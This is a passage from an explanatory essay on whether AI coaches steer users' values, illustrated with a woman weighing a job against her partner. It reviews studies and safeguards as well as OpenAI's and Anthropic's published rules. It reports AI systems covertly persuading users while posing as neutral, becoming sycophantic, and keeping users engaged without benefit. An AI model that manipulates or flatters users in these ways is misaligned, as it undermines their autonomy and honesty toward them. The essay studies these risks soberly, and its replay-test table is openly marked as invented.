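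A less strict view allows a coach to challenge people if it is open about doing so. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed something close to this, an AI that would question people as Socrates did, pointing out contradictions, vague terms and weak evidence, but with no moral theory of its own to defend. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that such an adviser could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. Logic can determine some of them, since whether two claims contradict each other doesn't depend on one's values. But most people's views contain many contradictions, and an adviser that kept pointing out the ones in what Ruth said about loyalty would weaken only that side of her views.

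Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, prefers an adviser that knows the user and reasons with her. It would keep two models of Ruth, one of who she is now and one of who she wants to become, and aim its advice at narrowing the gap. The difficulty, which he calls the Anchoring Problem, arises when she rejects the advice and says that isn't what she wants. There are three possible reasons:

| Why Ruth disagrees | What the adviser should do |
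|---|---|
| It misunderstood her from the start | Admit the mistake and correct its model |
| Her values have really changed | Accept the change and update its model |
| She still holds the value but finds it hard to live up to | Question her before accepting the change |

An adviser that "drops anchor" holds Ruth to her old values even after she has outgrown them, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says today, including excuses. Lang's solution is for the adviser and Ruth to exchange reasons, with a higher burden of proof for changes that are sudden, large and poorly explained. If Ruth has always put her career first and announces one evening that it no longer matters, the adviser should ask what happened, and might ask whether she has felt this way before and whether she feels relieved or guilty. It can decline to update its model of her, but it can't overrule her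 decision. When the evidence is unclear, it should wait.

This seems a good description of what a thoughtful friend does, but it depends on the adviser's first model of Ruth being right. If the adviser wrongly treats her as ambitious because it assumes this of most people, Ruth has to persuade it otherwise. Lang calls a related danger the Interference Problem. A user who thinks the machine knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about herself, and then make it true by acting on it. Lang replies that advertisers, friends and relatives influence people all the time, so the aim should be better influence rather than none. He suggests that the adviser should by default use plain text, state facts with as little bias as possible and avoid emotional appeals.

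The most permissive view is that a coach may promote values that the user would endorse on reflection. Lang's proposal also leans this way, since the adviser speaks for the person the user hopes to be. The argument for this view is that people fall short of their own standards and often want help meeting them. If Ruth has said for years that she wants to be someone who keeps promises, and she promised her partner five more years in their town, a coach helps her by reminding her of that promise, even if she finds it annoying.

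Lang acknowledges several difficulties. Ruth's idea of the person she hopes to be may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and may change from year to year. She may also face what philosophers call a hard choice, in which neither option is better overall and she has to commit to one. In that case, she has no existing answer for the adviser to find. Lang quotes the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's complaint that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". He thinks the complaint fails against an adviser that leaves the decision to the user, but a confident prediction could still influence that decision. Ruth's approval afterwards wouldn't rule this out, because the coaching may have shaped her approval too.

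How strongly a coach may influence a client probably depends on whether the client chose the goal before the coaching began. Bloom's users had already chosen theirs, so it could encourage them quite freely. Ruth hasn't chosen hers, and open challenge looks like the most defensible approach for her, provided the assistant questions both of her options equally hard.

### How an AI coach differs from a human one

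Human coaches have leanings too, and clients adopt them. In 1955 the psychologist David Rosenthal reported measuring the moral values of 12 psychotherapy patients before and after treatment. The values of those who improved had moved towards their therapist's. The sample was tiny, and patients who come to resemble their therapists may simply look healthier to other professionals. Still, the study suggests that good intentions and professional training don't prevent therapists from passing on their values.

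Coaches may share a leaning with the models. ICF's definition of coaching includes inspiring clients to "maximize their personal and professional potential", which is closer to growth and achievement than to duty or custom. People who become coaches presumably find that aim attractive.

The clearest difference is scale. Suppose 1,000 coaches see 50 clients each, and half the coaches lean towards careers and half towards relationships. If each coach sways one client in ten, they sway 5,000 people, 2,500 in each direction. A model that talks to a million people and sways one in a hundred sways 10,000, all in the same direction if its leaning is consistent. A second opinion is also harder to get. Ruth could see another coach, but a new chat window gives her the same model, and other companies' models may lean similarly. Lang expects many personalised assistants to be less risky than one central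 system. That seems right only if the assistants differ, and many may run on the same few models.

A coach who charges by the session profits when Ruth keeps coming, which is one reason for the rule about clients who no longer benefit. A company that sells subscriptions has the same incentive, and it also has detailed records of what brings people back. In a study by Jörke and colleagues, people who had Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people without it but exercised about the same amount. The researchers had no subscriptions to sell, but a company that did might reasonably count the extra time as a success.

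Human and AI coaches differ less in supervision than one might expect. Counsellors in the United States need a licence, but ICF itself describes coaching as unregulated, and anyone can call themselves a coach. A credentialed coach, though, is a named person who has agreed to a code, and a body hears complaints about her. She also remains responsible for any AI tool she uses. When Ruth talks to a general assistant on her own, no coach is responsible, and any published rules for the model's behaviour come from the company that sells it.

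An AI coach has one advantage: researchers can test it on the same dilemma as often as they like, which they couldn't do with a human coach. So far they have mostly used this to compare models with each other. No study appears to have given the same dilemmas to human and AI coaches and measured which way their clients' values move. The Aimi study comes closest, but it compared technique, and its only human coach was a novice. A proper test would need many human coaches to show how much their leanings vary and whether they cancel out.

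## Design safeguards and the evidence for them

A company could meet every requirement in ICF's framework and still sell a coach that leads Ruth towards the job, so the product's design matters a lot. In large experiments, warnings and labels, two of the easiest safeguards to add, did not noticeably reduce the influence of AI-written text. The evidence for the other safeguards is mostly indirect, and some have only been proposed.

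### Warnings about bias

If Ruth's assistant tends to favour growth over connection, the obvious remedy is to tell her. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this kind of warning in a March 2026 *Science Advances* study. Its two experiments involved 2,582 people and a biased writing assistant (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

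In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could press tab to accept them. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing. On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too.

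The second experiment tested the warning on 1,097 people whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. The participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, while GPT-4 made suggestions that favoured one side. The researchers told some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others straight after. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion towards the assistant's side, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

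Most of the people who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, which may be why the warnings failed. People who are told that a text is biased still have to find the bias before they can correct for it. Ruth would find this harder than the essay writers did, because an assistant's bias may lie partly in the questions it doesn't ask.

Williams-Ceci offers several explanations for the shift that point to different remedies. People may have brought their opinions into line with what they had just written, or worked out their opinions from it. If so, writing without the assistant first should help. Or the suggestions may have made one side's arguments easier to think of, in which case people need to hear the other side or wait. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions fits this explanation a little better, though the suggestions could still have influenced what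 they wrote in their own words.

The researchers made the assistant biased on purpose and measured only short-term effects. They also wonder whether a warning would work if it appeared beside each suggestion. A coach could do something similar by always pairing "What would you regret not having tried?" with "What would you regret having left?" Ruth then wouldn't have to find the bias herself, but this pairing is untested.

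### Labels that identify an AI

Labels are meant for people who don't know that a machine wrote what they are reading. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and it rose by an average of 9.74 points.

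| Comparison | Difference in the rise | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |

Either difference could easily be due to chance, although most people believed what they were told about the author (94.6% of those given the AI label and 89.3% of those given the human one). Even at the lower end of the second interval, the AI label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect.

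Labels may still work a little for some people. When Gallegos and colleagues left out participants who hadn't believed the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Older people also reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views and called the model an expert, so a less flattering label might work better.

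The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots, including AI coaches, to tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. Ruth already knows she is talking to an AI. Labels would be more useful to her if they marked the model's sentences on her stored values card, because after a few months she may not remember which ones were hers. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of label.

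### A list the user writes first

Before the chat, Ruth could write down what matters most to her, in order, so that the assistant's opening question and the names it gives her values can't affect the list. Kim and colleagues support the general idea that reflection should start with the user. They call this internal origination, and it is one of five design principles they base on philosophy and earlier research. They cite a study in which people keeping a journal found unrequested AI prompts intrusive, but how intrusive a prompt feels doesn't show whether it steers the user.

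Some related evidence comes from investment decisions. Rahman and colleagues mention ExtendAI, which adds feedback to reasons the user has already written down. Its developers compared it with an assistant that made recommendations. ExtendAI fitted in better with people's own thinking, while the recommendations gave them more new ideas. Ruth may want new ideas, so having her do all the thinking first has a drawback.

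People's views can still change after they state them. Participants in the second autocomplete experiment had given their opinions weeks earlier, and those in the label experiment only minutes before, yet opinions shifted in both groups. A list written beforehand is therefore more useful for revealing a shift than for preventing one. Having reasons ready can protect a value, but working them out can also change it, so Ruth should probably write her ranking before she starts to justify it.

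Ruth should also not show the assistant her list at first. If the assistant sees loyalty at the top, it may build the whole conversation around it, and its summary will then match her list whatever else she says. If it writes the summary without seeing the list, a mismatch is informative, because it could come from the assistant's assumptions or from something Ruth left out because it was too obvious or too embarrassing to write down.

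### Measuring again after a delay

The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had faded by the next task. They explain this with research on what comes easily to mind. An idea someone has just used influences how she interprets the next thing she reads, but the influence weakens with time. If that is right, the chat will influence Ruth's answers less a week later than it does that evening. Waiting is also free and doesn't require the company's cooperation.

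It is much harder for her to tell whether she has shifted. Even if her values stay the same, her score will vary from one sitting to the next. For 95% of people whose values haven't changed, the difference between two scores should fall within

$$\pm\, 1.96 \times s \times \sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores and *r* is the correlation between the two sittings. The results of the neutral-assistant experiment suggest an *s* of about 0.84. If *r* is 0.8, which would be good for a short questionnaire, the range is about ±1.04. The average shift with ChatGPT was 0.43, so Ruth couldn't tell a shift of that size from ordinary variation. She could average about six sittings before the chat and six after it, but by then she might be answering from memory.

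A company can measure much smaller shifts than Ruth can, because it has thousands of users. Before releasing a new model, it could test whether people's priorities shift during a chat and whether they have shifted back a week later. No coaching company appears to have published such a test. Ruth would probably find it more useful to ask herself again what she wants to do, on several days and without opening the app.

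A delay doesn't protect against influence that lasts, as the covert persuasion did in Teng and colleagues' experiment. It also can't show whether Ruth is right to keep a lasting change.

### Futures that go badly

A simulated older self can steer people through the life story that a model invents for it. Meeting several selves lets the user compare stories, and people who met the selves from both of their options moved in both directions. But all those selves had lived good lives. No trial discussed here has simulated failures too, so that part of the safeguard is a proposal. For Ruth it might look like this:

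| | Things go well | Things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the job | She runs a department, and her partner has settled in | The relationship ends, and she dislikes the work |
| She stays | She finds better work nearby, and the couple are happy | She resents her partner, and her career stalls |

The model still makes many choices in a grid like this, even though the grid looks even-handed. If Ruth could lose her relationship by moving but only a promotion by staying, the bad futures make staying look better. The designers could try to match the losses, but then they would have to decide how much career disappointment is as bad as losing a partner, which is roughly the question Ruth came to answer. It would be better for her to name the losses herself before the model writes anything.

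Stories about bad futures could also frighten people more than they should. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review research showing that people overestimate how long a setback will make them miserable and how long a success will keep them happy, partly because they focus on one event and forget everything else in their lives, and partly because they underestimate how well they cope. A vivid scene of Ruth alone in a strange city might strengthen both errors. A more realistic but less dramatic story might have her separated, sad for a year or two and then reasonably content.

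Designers could also leave out the cloned face and voice. Participants cared most about hearing how satisfied the older self was and what gave its life meaning, and considerably less about how realistic it looked. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want designers to disclose a simulation's limits and to aim for "awareness over acceptance", but the results on warnings suggest that disclosure is unlikely to be enough. Confidence doesn't seem to protect people either, because participants who began with a stronger sense of agency were more likely to change their choice, though they may just have felt freer to reconsider.

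### Links to the user's own words

When an assistant tells Ruth that she values independence, it can show her the entries it used. This addresses steering through summaries because she can check whether the entries support the conclusion. The topic map in the study by Yun and colleagues had evidence trails of this kind.

Research on other systems suggests that showing the evidence helps people use them well. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which users thought more critically when a system revealed its assumptions. Yun and colleagues cite another in which a chatbot became easier to use when it displayed what it had understood from the conversation and what it was assuming. Neither result shows that people would reject a wrong account of their values. Yun and colleagues also warn that people may rely too heavily on a system's explanations.

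Links also lead only to entries the system has chosen, so they can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose Ruth's profile lists independence and links to nine entries in which she wanted to get away. Six of the nine may be replies to an assistant that had asked about independence, and in four other entries she may have been glad that somebody was waiting for her at home. A fairer display would include the strongest evidence against each value and mark which entries answered the assistant's questions. It could also show how many entries have nothing to do with the value, since a model may wrongly treat silence about a value as indifference to it.

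All this is a lot to read. Studies that Kim and colleagues cite found that people keep control without feeling overwhelmed if a system reveals its workings gradually. Ruth might first see one supporting and one opposing entry, and open the rest if she wants to. The model would still choose those two, and many users would never look further.

### A blind choice between profiles

People often recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. A coach can check for this by showing users several profiles without saying which is theirs. Yun and colleagues used profiles opposite to the user's own, but these are too easy to reject. A better test would mix the user's profile with four that the same model had written for people of similar age and background. A user who was guessing would pick the right profile one time in five, and get three such sets right less than 1% of the time.

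The profiles would have to leave out Ruth's job, her town and her turns of phrase, or she could recognise her own without considering the values. Even if she picked correctly every time, the profile might still have her values in the wrong order. To test the order, the coach could show her two versions that differ only in whether achievement or dependability comes first. If she has no clear preference between them, the coach has no good reason to tell her which value matters more.

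Blind choice reduces the influence of labels and confident presentation, but not of the conversation. If an hour of questions has made Ruth feel ambitious, she may sincerely choose the ambitious profile. People also like flattering descriptions, so the profiles in a line-up should be equally flattering. The test works best on a day when she hasn't talked to the assistant, but nobody seems to have tried this version yet.

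### Memory that users can correct

ChatGPT and Claude both let users view and delete what the assistant has stored about them. These controls address the loop in which a summary of Ruth affects the next conversation, which then appears to confirm the summary. She could delete the note about her suffocating town, or add that she wrote it after a bad day.

Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made some models more sycophantic, so deleting a profile may help, though old chats alone also had an effect in some models. They didn't test user controls over memory. To do that, researchers would have to let some users correct what the assistant remembers about them and see whether it steered those users less than others.

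How well these controls work depends largely on whether people use them. Dash found that ChatGPT writes nearly all its notes without being asked, so users might not know there was anything to correct. Deletion can also be incomplete. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, deleting a chat did not delete the notes from it, which users had to remove separately. A summary drawn from several notes could also remain after the notes were deleted.

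Ruth may also change or delete notes that are true. For example, she might delete a note saying that she avoids arguments with her partner, because she dislikes reading it. That is her right, and it isn't steering, but it would make the assistant's record of her more flattering. Kim and colleagues suggest that a system should offer help as proposals that users can accept, postpone or reject. For memory, this would mean asking Ruth before storing a conclusion about her. The system could also keep her exact words and the date beside each conclusion, so that she could see what had changed since.

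### The replay test

To find out how much of a profile comes from the model, someone could keep Ruth's answers fixed and change the model. The procedure is simple. Save everything she wrote, give it to several models with the same instruction to name her five main values, and compare the lists. No coaching company appears to have published such a test, so these results are invented:

| Value | Model A | Model B | Model C |
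|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | yes | yes | yes |
| Caring for her own circle | yes | yes | yes |
| Self-direction in action | yes | yes | no |
| Being dependable | no | yes | yes |
| Personal security | yes | no | yes |
| Stimulation | yes | no | no |
| Face | no | yes | no |
| Tradition | no | no | yes |

Only achievement and caring are on all three lists. The other three values on each list depend on which model Ruth used. If she had seen only model A's list, she might have concluded that she craves excitement, while model C's list would have suggested tradition instead. The other values could still be right. Being dependable may be very important to her, and model A may have missed it.

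Some of the differences could be random, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The tester should first run each model several times. Suppose two runs of one model share four of five values on average, while lists from two different models share three, as they do here. Switching models then accounts for only one of the two changed values, because the other would have changed anyway. The tester could measure the effect of the company's instructions in the same way, by running one model with several different prompts.

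The replay test covers only how a model interprets Ruth's answers. She gave those answers in reply to one assistant's questions, and another assistant might have led her to talk about different things. A simulated Ruth could answer new questions, but this wouldn't help much because digital twins predict individuals poorly. A tester could instead stop the saved conversation at several points and have each model generate the next message. If one model usually generates questions about the job and another about her partner, the choice of assistant affects the conversation too.

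### What agreement can't show

The three models' lists shared two values out of five, more than chance would usually produce. If each model picked five of Schwartz's 19 values at random, all three lists would have an average of about 0.35 values in common. But models don't pick at random, and they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

Suppose a model lists self-direction for 90% of people who really do put it near the top and for 30% of people who don't. Half of all users are in the first group. How much Ruth learns from three models listing it depends on whether their mistakes are independent:

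| What Ruth sees | Happens if it is a top value | Happens if it isn't | Chance that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model lists it | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Three models list it, with independent mistakes | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| Three models list it, with identical mistakes | 90% | 30% | 75% |

In the last case, the second and third models add nothing. Real models are presumably somewhere in between, but audits have found that their values are very similar, so assuming that their mistakes are independent would be unwise.

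A tester can look for a shared leaning by giving the same models other people's answers. If the models list achievement for 18 of 20 strangers and caring for 19, then the fact that they all agreed on those two values for Ruth is very weak evidence about her in particular. If they list being dependable for only 4 of the 20, that value is more informative about her, even though model A left it out. A tester could also submit a conversation with almost nothing personal in it, because any values the models name for that user would come mainly from their priors.

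If nearly every stranger's list includes caring, the comparison can't show whether the models add it by default or nearly every stranger cares about other people. To find out, the tester needs evidence from outside the models, such as the strangers' own questionnaire answers or accounts from people who know them well.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also try to prevent steering by describing how a model should behave and training it accordingly. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of the behaviour it wants from its models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. The company organised the new version around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates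 Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In the passage most relevant to Ruth, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (in Mowshowitz's 2026 commentary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may offer information, point out consequences the user has overlooked or suggest taking more time to think. It may also help the user see that a harder choice would better serve their deeper commitments. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

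That would rule out an assistant that announces Ruth's true values and plans her move. It leaves open how the model should judge what her deeper commitments are, or which consequences she has overlooked. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Ruth's case is difficult because both her ambition and her relationship could count as deep commitments.

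OpenAI also addresses flattery. By default, the model should approach questions objectively and not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it, though users can ask it to take one. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI committed to optimising for the user's benefit and not for revenue or time spent on its service, which addresses the incentive to keep users coming back.

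Under the new guidance on memory, the model should use past conversations to understand the user, but it should not generalise too far from them or let them override her current request. Mowshowitz reports that the model should also work this information in silently or naturally when it can. This makes the conversation smoother but conflicts with showing Ruth which old notes influenced a reply.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has similar aims. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to help people think well by their own standards and to respect their right to reach their own conclusions. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. To help Claude recognise manipulation, Anthropic tells it that something has probably gone wrong if it is influencing someone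 in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

Teng and colleagues' chatbot would fail that test because it posed as neutral while pushing people towards one side. The test could easily miss an unintended leaning, though. If Ruth is asked about regret only because such questions are common in the model's training text, there is no hidden aim to disclose.

### Whether the models comply

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, although the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version of the Model Spec.

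*SpecEval* tested whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. The researchers took more than 100 statements from those guidelines, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. They tested 16 models from six developers and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. This standard is fairly lenient, since a developer's model ought at least to pass when another of that developer's models is the judge. The test also came before the October 2026 revision and wasn't about coaching.

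Using a model as the judge has the same problem as relying on agreement between models. If the coach and the judge both lean towards growth, the judge may not flag a reply that favours the job. The balanced-looking reply that Ruth received earlier would probably pass under either company's rules, because it recommended nothing, contained no false statement and ended by inviting her to reflect.

A better test of whether a model respects users' agency would compare its replies to hundreds of dilemmas like Ruth's, with the partners' roles swapped in half of them. The testers would have to set a limit in advance, such as allowing the final question to favour the move in no more than 55% of replies. Even an equal split wouldn't be right for every user, because one side of some decisions deserves more attention. The testers would also need to measure users' priorities before and after, as Rahman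 and colleagues did. No published test of either company's rules appears to include both the comparison of replies and the measurement of priorities.
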